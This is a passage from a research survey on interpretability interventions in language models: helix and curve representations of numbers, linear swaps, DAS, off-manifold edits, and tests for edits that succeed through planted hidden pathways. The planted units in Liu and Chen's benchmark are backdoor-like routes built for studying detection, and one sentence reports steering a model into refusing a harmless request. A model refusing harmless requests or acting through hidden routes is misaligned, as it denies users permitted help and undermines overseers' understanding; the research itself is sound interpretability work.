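Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied the method to sums a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They studied GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, which solved 80.5% of the sums, along with Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%). All three models treat each of these numbers as a single token. The hypothesis was that the activation at the token for a has the form

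helix(a) = C·B(a)
B(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first entry of B(a) grows steadily with the number. The other entries come in pairs, and each pair traces a circle as the number increases. The pair with period 10 has the same values for numbers with the same last digit, and the pair with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. An ordinary helix, shaped like a spring, combines a line with one circle, while this one combines a line with four.

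The test went as follows.

1. At each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression to find the matrix C that reproduced them best.
2. They took pairs of sums that differ only in the first number, such as 61 + 30 as the base and 25 + 30 as the source.
3. In the base run, they replaced the activation at the first number's token with the fitted point helix(25).
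4. They recorded how much this raised the model's score for the source's answer, 55, and averaged the result over 100 pairs.

For comparison, they inserted the source's real activation, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in *a*. The table covers addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. For each fit, it gives the rise in score as a percentage of the rise from the whole activation, each at its best layer. The last column gives the rise from the whole activation.

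| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Rise from whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% | 6.70 |

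On addition, swapping in the helix fit came closest to the effect of swapping in the whole activation, and the polynomial did much worse. For *a* modulo 2, even the whole activation had little effect, so the percentages for that task are less informative. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles also did better than the other two fits at most of the sizes that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried.

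The comparison doesn't test a straight line separately, but the polynomial includes a linear term and still does poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also simulated addition along a line fitted to GPT-J's number activations. The line had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. For numbers from 0 to 99, that R² corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is large enough to make most sums wrong.

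A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so it needs controls. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, patching in the resulting helix had no appreciable effect on the answer. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components, so the curve predicts usable activations for numbers left out of the fit.

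In an ablation, removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This is evidence that addition needs those directions, but not evidence about the shape, because deleting them would remove the number whether its values lay on a helix or on a line.

The inserted values were also close to natural ones. Attention in these models looks only backwards, and the text before the first number was the same in every prompt for a given model, so each number produces exactly one activation at its token, which the helix point approximates. The helix lies in a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions, so the experiment compares two flat subspaces rather than a curved edit with a flat one. The helix's subspace worked better, which suggests that the directions in which activations vary most are not the ones that matter most for addition.

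### The same activation in other tasks

The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may represent numbers with additional structure that the helix does not capture.

The first five tasks in the table allow a sharper comparison, because GPT-J receives identical text up to and including the number a. The activation at that token is therefore identical across these tasks, and only the information passed from it to later tokens can differ.

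The ranking for subtraction is the same as for addition. For division by 5, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix, which suggests that the circles add little and that a smooth measure of size carries most of the useful information. For multiplication by 1.5, the principal components reach 85% and the helix only 66%, so the model must use something that the helix leaves out. The helix describes numbers well for addition, but it might have seemed mediocre if tested only on multiplication.

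### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, which the text doesn't state. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

The count is stored along a curve, although it appears to be stored along a line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of the variation among them.

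To change the count, the team used the edit

h' = h − μ_old + μ_new

where μ_old and μ_new are the average activations for the old and new counts. In their test prompt, the current line had 42 characters, the implied limit was 50, and the expected next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its punctuation. The model should therefore break the line. Substituting the averages for other counts changed whether it did, and the edit worked even when the team restricted it to the six dimensions.

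The original activation is h = μ_old + e, where μ_old is the average activation for its count and e is its offset from that average. The edit changes this to μ_new + e, which lands near the curve because μ_new is also on the curve and the offset stays the same. The edited activation is natural if that offset can occur with the new count, which is the free-combination condition for a natural swap.

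The edit has the form of a shift, but the vector is different for each pair of counts. With 150 counts, there are 22,350 such vectors. A single vector for "ten characters more" would point the wrong way on most of a twisting curve. The researcher must also know the old count to subtract the right average.

Each average covers a single count, so it stays closer to the curve than an average over a range would. It may still lie slightly inside the bend, since probes for the count were off by about five characters, an error that Gurnee and colleagues attribute to noise in the representation. They also edited the last two tokens together, giving the earlier one a count six lower so that the two positions agreed.

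The published test compares the six-dimensional edit with one that uses the whole average vectors, so it does not show whether a swap along the linear probe's single direction would fail. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons to think it might. On a line, 150 positions would either crowd together or need very long vectors. Later attention heads also compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to align with the other, which is impossible in one dimension.

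### Comparing numbers along one direction

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) presents the strongest contrary case. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on completing sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". At layer 13, the activations for the first number lie on a visible curve. Yet swapping activations along a single direction, found with DAS, changes which of the two numbers the model treats as larger.

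Suppose the base is (12, 61) and the source is (99, 61). After a successful swap, the model outputs 12 rather than 99, even though 12 is less than 61. It treats the first number as the larger one and then outputs the first number in the base prompt. IIA therefore measures whether the model outputs the number in the intended position.

Hindupur and colleagues propose that the model compares two numbers as follows.

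1. At the first number's last token, its size appears along a direction u.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this size to the second number's last token, where it appears along another direction, v₁.
3. The second number's size is already there, along v₂. The two add up to v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ convert them to positions. The sum lies in a plane.
4. Neurons in layer 14 respond to parts of that plane. Some compare the numbers within a limited range, and others register which range the numbers are in.
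5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds for the whole range, and write the outcome along one direction.
6. Later layers use the outcome to select a position and output the number there.

The team fitted the DAS directions on 128 examples and tested the edits on 400 others. The table gives IIA for the first digit of the answer. A dash means Hindupur and colleagues did not run the test.

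| Edit | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u at the first number, layer 13 | 0.940 | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 0.072 | – |
| v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
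| Outcome direction, layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

The plane has two dimensions out of 3,584, but swapping it works almost as well as swapping the whole activation at the same layer. This suggests that later layers get nearly all the information they use for the comparison from the plane. Freezing twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 greatly weakened the edit's effect, as the proposed algorithm predicts.

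The plane swap does much better than the full swap when scored on the whole answer instead of its first digit. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so copying the whole activation at the last token also copies the source's last digit. With (55, 33) as the base and (55, 70) as the source, the full swap makes Qwen answer 30. When the second number differs, the full swap's score at layer 14 therefore falls from 0.985 to 0.115, while the plane swap's stays at 0.940.

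The plane is easy to edit partly because any first number can occur with any second number, and v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular. The natural states therefore form a nearly rectangular grid within the plane, so swapping a coordinate between two of them gives a state close to another natural one. The number's curve also extends into other dimensions, but its shape there does not matter if the comparing neurons barely respond to it. A linear edit can therefore succeed on a curved variable.

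The numbers lie along a straight direction u, but they are not evenly spaced, because position along u grows roughly with the logarithm of the number. This doesn't affect a swap, which copies the source's position. Adding a fixed vector along u would multiply the number instead of adding to it, so the vector that takes 10 to 20 would take 40 to about 80.

### A natural edit that fails and an unnatural one that works

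The score for u is the highest of the layer-13 results for the first number, but it is hard to interpret. The text before the first number is always the same, so each two-digit number has a single activation at its last token, and there are only 90 natural activations. Swapping u from 99 into 12 gives an activation that matches 99 along u and 12 in every other direction, which no prompt of this form produces. The full swap inserts the natural activation for 99, yet it succeeds only 7% of the time.

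Both edits set the position along u to the same value. If later layers read only u at that token, both edits would work equally well. Something else in the activation must therefore affect the comparison.

The swap along u succeeds even though it leaves the first digit's token unchanged. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the full swap's failure, that the first digit's token still belongs to 12 and so doesn't match the second.

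Alternatively, DAS may have found a shortcut. In the linear network of Makelov and colleagues, for example, swapping the first two coordinates together has no effect, but swapping along the diagonal between them does. With such a shortcut, a one-dimensional swap typically beats a swap of everything at the same place. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts and cite the attention head and the neurons as partial reassurance. They also refitted u from a second starting point and got nearly the same direction, but both searches could have found the same shortcut.

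The evidence is firmer at the second number's token. There, v₂ is the direction in which activations vary most, so it was not chosen for its effect on the output. The team avoided DAS for v₂ because the direction DAS found partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number. On the first digit of the answer, neither v₂ nor the plane outperforms the corresponding full swap. Both do better on the whole number when the second number differs, but in that case the full swap is hurt by copying the source's last digit. The plane is therefore stronger evidence than u that the model compares numbers linearly.

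Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these edits are sufficient to change the answer. The model might have another way to compare numbers correctly without the directions. When they extended the task to three numbers, the edits changed too few answers for IIA to be informative, so they measured changes in the answers' scores instead.

An earlier study also supports the idea that models make comparisons using linear representations. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and shifted the activation at the second name along the direction most closely associated with birth year. In versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this changed more answers than shifting it along a random direction.

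However, their measure counted every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction. The result also depended heavily on the size of the shift. For latitude, the chosen direction was little better than a random one. This is weak evidence against a linear representation, because Llama answered only 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly without any edit.

### A visible circle that the sum does not use

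The curve a researcher sees may not be the one the model computes with. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six steps around the circle that the months form at the token naming the month.

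DAS found the starting month, weekday or hour at the last token of the question, just before the MLP of layer 18. Swapping it there gave an IIA above 95%, as did swapping the number to be added. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours, usually the largest size the team tried. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the two inputs. From layer 18 onwards, swaps could change the answer, but the answers did not reliably form a circle at this token until layers 22 to 25.

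Swaps between different kinds of question are the best evidence that the model computes a sum. Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14. This swap produced the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong, so the model had often computed the sum correctly even when its answer was wrong.

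The swaps from months into addition also raised the probability of 114, which sometimes overtook 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. If so, the inserted value, though natural in a calendar question, is incomplete in an addition prompt.

They also steered the answers with circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which they had fitted on addition alone. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only after they multiplied the target radius by 10. Such a strong edit could trigger routes the model does not normally use, so the swaps, which needed no amplification, are better evidence.

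These results suggest another way to get a false negative. If a researcher saw the circle of months and tried to swap it at the last token in layer 18, the edit would probably fail because the circle has not yet formed there, even though the model is using the month at that point. The circle is present by layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered weekdays in the same model.

### One variable, several readings

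The task can also change the shape a variable takes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts stating when each of three people did something, followed by one of several questions. When the question was who came first, a circle of dates was the best fit to the activations at the end of the prompt. When the question was about the season or the temperature, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct grouped the dates into clusters instead.

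Tiblias and colleagues note that the scores for different shapes were often close. In their causal test, they added random noise to the subspace at the date's token. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model depends on information in that subspace, but not that it uses the shape, because noise would damage a circle, a line or a set of clusters alike.

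The difference between the number tasks makes sense because adding requires the exact value, and circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 keep neighbouring numbers apart. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which any steadily increasing coordinate preserves. The model also uses the character count for a comparison, but it must separate up to 150 positions finely enough to tell whether a word fits, and it uses the curve to do so.

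The helix and single-direction results come from different models, so the task may not be the only cause of the contrast. GPT-J's results on addition and division avoid this problem because the model and the activation stay the same and only the rest of the question changes. A swap that works for one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another, and a swap that fails may still work for a different task. Hindupur and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to quantities that can be ordered along a line and to the operation of finding the largest.

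## Measured distance from natural states and planted pathways

Some of the successful swaps in language models produced states that no prompt would produce, so success alone does not show that an edit used the model's normal mechanism. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how far edited activations lie from natural ones, or by planting a hidden pathway in a model and checking which successful edits depend on it.

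### How far common edits land

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common kinds of edit leave activations from natural ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between two class averages to activations from 100 contexts, at four token positions and in every layer, following an earlier experiment on how models link entities to their attributes. In layer 25 of the same model, they replaced 2,000 activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which would ideally match the originals. They also took 1,000 activations edited by Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model. For each edited activation, they found the natural activation that the edit should have reproduced.

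Grant and colleagues mainly used earth mover's distance, the average distance that the edited points would have to move to match the natural ones. For example, if the natural activations are at 0 and 10 on a line and the edited ones are at 1 and 9, the distance is 1. As a baseline, they used the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three kinds of edit produced distances above this baseline.

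Earth mover's distance compares whole sets of activations, so it can miss errors in individual edits. For example, the distance would be zero if an edit that should leave the weekday alone turned every Monday activation into a natural Thursday one and vice versa. Grant and colleagues also found that the layer with the smallest distance did not necessarily look the least divergent in plots of the activations.

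They therefore used several other measures, including the local principal-component residual, which applies to a single edited activation. To compute it, they took a natural activation and its nearest neighbours, found the few directions that account for at least 95% of the variation among them, and treated those directions as a flat patch of the manifold. The residual is the distance from the edited activation to this patch.

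The result depends on which patch the researcher uses. Grant and colleagues describe taking the patch at the nearest natural activation, but their formula takes the smallest residual over all patches. On a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the patches are practically tangent lines. A point 1.5 from the centre is 0.5 from the tangent at the nearest point of the circle. But two other tangents pass through it, so the formula gives a residual of almost zero, and a shift that overshoots the circle would look natural.

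These measurements do not isolate curvature as the cause of the divergence. A sparse autoencoder loses some information even if every feature is straight, and a shift by class averages ignores how activations vary within a class. In the Boundless DAS experiment, adding the loss that rewards natural-looking swaps reduced the distance without lowering IIA, as long as its weight was small. The swaps were still linear, so at least part of the original divergence came from the choice of subspace and could be avoided while keeping the edits linear. Grant and colleagues add that divergence does not by itself invalidate a method or its conclusions.

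### A dispute over a successful swap

Before these measurements, Makelov and colleagues had argued that a swap can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Besides their toy network, they studied how GPT-2 completes prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes little to the task.

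Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the hidden neurons of that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the share of the score gap between the right and wrong names that each swap removed. A share above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
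| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations, the disconnected part, have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever has no effect on the three main name-copying heads. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and swapping all the MLP's neurons slightly favoured the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway, and called it an interpretability illusion.

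Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two genuine signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because exact cancellation should be rare, and because DAS still found an effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found MLP directions that changed a recalled fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but failed the same two checks.

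In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion". Natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well have a disconnected part. They consider finding such a direction a discovery about the network's geometry.

They argue that even the legitimate direction fails the test in the toy network, where the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Changes to the hidden state perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) don't affect the output. The third coordinate carries the signal, and removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this remainder, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, gives 1.8 when it should give 5.

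But that calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, whereas a swap along a line requires length 1. With the right length, the swap gives exactly 5, so the legitimate direction passes. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), also passes because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1), so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Removing only the first coordinate would distinguish them, but the definition of a disconnected direction doesn't justify removing only that one. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

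Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments, in which swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything, since they often see much higher accuracy with DAS. They also point out that the score gap can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect here is larger than in that example, because GPT-2's odds for the right name are normally about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the gap would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this substantial for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

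The reply is stronger on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce that one answer. This objection does not apply to the name task, where they tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task, it reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a partial effect in the MLP means, and neither had a model whose hidden route they knew in advance. A study provided such models in September 2026, after both papers had appeared.

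### Planting a hidden route

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

1. They chose a direction in the input to a later MLP and found the highest value that any test prompt produced along it.
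2. They added a unit that becomes active only above that value plus a small margin. The unit is silent on every test prompt, so the model's normal answers stay the same. Each modified model received 24 such units.
3. They connected the units to the output in one of four ways: directly, through one existing neuron, through 64 neurons, or through 128 neurons that they kept within their natural ranges.
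4. They edited an earlier activation and recorded the answer with the planted units on and off. If the edit succeeded only with the units on, they labelled it a wrong-route success.

Half of the units respond when an edit overshoots along a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, and the other half respond to directions in which natural activations barely vary. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The edits included swaps of whole activations, shifts by up to five times the difference between class averages, and several versions of DAS.

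Each detection method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-route success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation and the local principal-component residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the same two measures never exceeded 0.62.

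Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small edit can change the answer through a planted route, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger edit. Distance is somewhat informative when failed edits are included. The local residual then scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the planted units supplied more than half of the decision. But it did not help identify which successful edits to trust, which is what researchers usually need to know.

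Grant and colleagues' null-space test did well in the ten-class synthetic network but was inconsistent in the language models. Its scores there ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, the task and the kind of route.

### Clamping the later units

The method that flagged no harmless edits in the ten-class network was Liu and Chen's clamping test. In the language models, it holds each later MLP neuron at the final token within its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. The test score is

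(D − D_clamped) / typical natural D

where D is the model's score for the answer it gave minus its score for the alternative. The typical natural D is the median size of this difference on unedited prompts, and Liu and Chen set negative results to zero. A result of 1 means that clamping removed as much of the decision as normally separates the two answers.

For the first three kinds of route, at least one unit leaves its natural range, and clamping can detect this. For the fourth, every neuron stays within its range, but the combination is unnatural. For such cases, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each layer's activation onto a flat patch through similar natural activations. The table gives the AUROCs.

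| Model and task | Local residual, first three kinds | Clamping, first three kinds | Clamping, combination only | Patch and clamping, combination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
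| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for the first three kinds partly follow from how the labels are made. If a planted unit is inactive on all natural prompts, clamping holds it at zero, which is almost the same as switching it off, the operation that creates the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat those results as a check that the method works and the fourth kind as the real test. Range clamping alone is weak on the fourth kind, except on GPT-2's verb task. Adding the patch helps in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but no method they tried was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

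### How readily DAS finds the route

If a planted route is easier to use than the model's own mechanism, DAS training tends to learn it. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with one of the first three kinds of route, the planted units supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. The share was lower on the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger. It was at most 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen.

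They then prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. High IIA in an unexpected subspace is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that subspace.

In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of ordinary DAS's successes on the pronoun task that relied mostly on planted units from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted version of DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted routes.

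### Unmodified models

Planted routes show what a test can detect, but not how often such routes occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied clamping to the unmodified models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. With standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models for any task and type of edit, and none did in Qwen.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 when the researchers excluded one leading direction, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four, about 30% each time. All of these successes came from edits at the final token, and they involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but that the edit had pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because there was no planted label to confirm them, and because later layers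 can compensate for clamping and distort the score.

The same restriction produced no such cases in Pythia-6.9B. Across three tasks, DAS succeeded 2,232 times with one leading direction removed, and none of those successes scored above 1. The model probably carries the relevant information in more directions than the one removed, which fits Wu and colleagues' account of distributed representations.

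In the models with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when single units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. The low rates for standard edits are therefore good evidence that these edits rarely depend on out-of-range neurons on these tasks, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations, which a swap creates when it joins values that never occur together. The test also does not cover attention or other token positions.

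### A part that outperforms the whole

Even without a planted route, a learned direction can change the output more than a swap of the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output score's sensitivity to each coordinate. To a first approximation, the effect of swapping along a direction d of length 1 is

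(w · d)(d · Δ)

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole swap. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output back.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the whole swap because it moves the activation 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the source and base are identical. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole swap has no effect, while the halfway swap has an effect of 0.5. In this case, the halfway direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, the pattern that Makelov and colleagues described.

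If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole swap, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The maximum is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the desired answer, so training favours directions near this maximum even if they move the activation away from natural states.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the prediction at the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a learned direction changed the choice between "terrible" and "great" at the end of a film review three times as much as swapping the whole activation. When they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the true effect of changing the input, the learned direction's effect came close to that of the whole swap across fourteen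 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The excess therefore came largely from the objective rather than from a cleaner representation of the variable.

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, swapping even the residual-stream direction, which they consider faithful, had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). A larger effect than the whole swap therefore doesn't prove that a direction is useless, but it isn't extra evidence for the direction either. The same applies to number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, where swapping one direction at the first number worked far better than swapping the whole activation.

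### Edits that the model absorbs

An edit may also have no effect because later layers correct it. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes moving the activation after the first layer step by step from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed within large regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched on or off along the way.

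These flat regions, or plateaus, are wider in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations towards chosen directions at constant length and measured how far a later layer's activation moved. Small rotations of natural activations had little effect, but some directions had more effect than others. The plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. Even if the model uses two directions, edits of the same strength along them can therefore give different results, because the model absorbs one edit and not the other.

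*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) extends the idea to steering. It proposes that the layers draw a disturbed activation into one of several basins, from which the model continues coherently. Steering a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. A shift that stops short of the basin's boundary could have almost no effect, even if a slightly stronger one would change the answer completely.

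This helps explain why steering weekdays along a chord produced jumps. It also implies that later layers may repair a small departure from the natural set, so that an imperfect linear swap still works, or may cancel a small linear edit to a variable the model uses. Trying several strengths can help detect such cancellation, but a stronger shift also moves further from natural activations, so a success at high strength may have come through a pathway the model does not normally use.

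Makelov and colleagues mention another source of misleading null results. In some models, normally inactive backup components take over when an experiment disables the usual ones, so the output stays the same even though the model normally depends on the disabled components. This compensation is a form of hidden pathway that hides a real effect instead of creating a false one.

### No labels for false failures

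Liu and Chen's benchmark labels successful edits that depend on a planted route, but not the opposite error, in which an edit fails even though the model uses the variable.

Their success rates suggest that planted routes can cause such failures. On GPT-2's pronoun task, directions that DAS had learned in the unmodified model succeeded 70% of the time when the planted routes used only unnatural combinations, which rarely decided the answer. The same directions succeeded 39–47% of the time with the other three kinds of route. Some planted units push towards the wrong answer, so they may have made some edits fail that would otherwise have worked. Rerunning each failed edit with these units off would identify such cases.

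That comparison would still not measure failures caused by curvature, because both tasks have only two answers and no ordered values between them. To measure those failures, researchers would need to plant a variable on a known curve in a language model, make the model's answers depend on it, and count how often linear edits fail to change it. The seven-weekday reader is a small version of this test, but its failure rate depends on its hand-set weights and does not apply to trained models.

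## What a failed linear edit says about the variable

No study has measured how often linear edits fail on variables that a language model uses, so researchers have to judge each failure by asking what could have caused it. The argument from a failed edit to an unused variable usually goes like this:

1. If the network uses the variable, changing the variable's value will change the answer in a predictable way.
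2. The researcher edited the activation, and the answer did not change in that way.
3. Therefore the network does not use the variable.

The first step is about changing the variable, while the second is about changing numbers that are supposed to hold it. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that the edited state carries the new value in a form that later layers can read. Without that premise, the failure means that either the network does not use the variable or the edit did not deliver the new value. In the seven-weekday reader, 30 of the 42 first-coordinate swaps fail although the network uses the weekday for every answer. The same error occurs in trained networks, as the small GRUs that repeat sequences show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns, about patching in general, that a failed patch does not prove that the variable is irrelevant.

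### Rival explanations

A failed edit has at least six possible explanations, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The variable is absent | Probes do no better than on a control task, and no edit gives the predicted answer except by an unused route |
| It is decodable but unused | Probes work, but deleting the directions they read does no harm |
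| The edit used the wrong subspace | A larger subspace, or the same edit at another layer, works |
| The edited state is off-manifold | Success depends on which values the researcher swaps, some failures give a third answer, and a natural state with the same value works |
| A redundant copy exists elsewhere | The edit works once the researcher also changes or disables the other copy |
| The optimisation failed | The score is low even on the training pairs, or varies between random seeds |

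Only the first two explanations mean that the network does not use the variable. A good probe result is evidence against the first but does little to distinguish among the other five. Several explanations can also hold at once, for instance when an edit uses a poor subspace and the network has a second copy of the variable.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example of redundant copies in which patching a backup name-copying head has little effect until researchers disable all the other heads that do the same job.

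### How far a failure should lower belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the network uses the variable after an edit has failed:

P(used | failure) = P(failure | used)·P(used) / [P(failure | used)·P(used) + P(failure | unused)·P(unused)]

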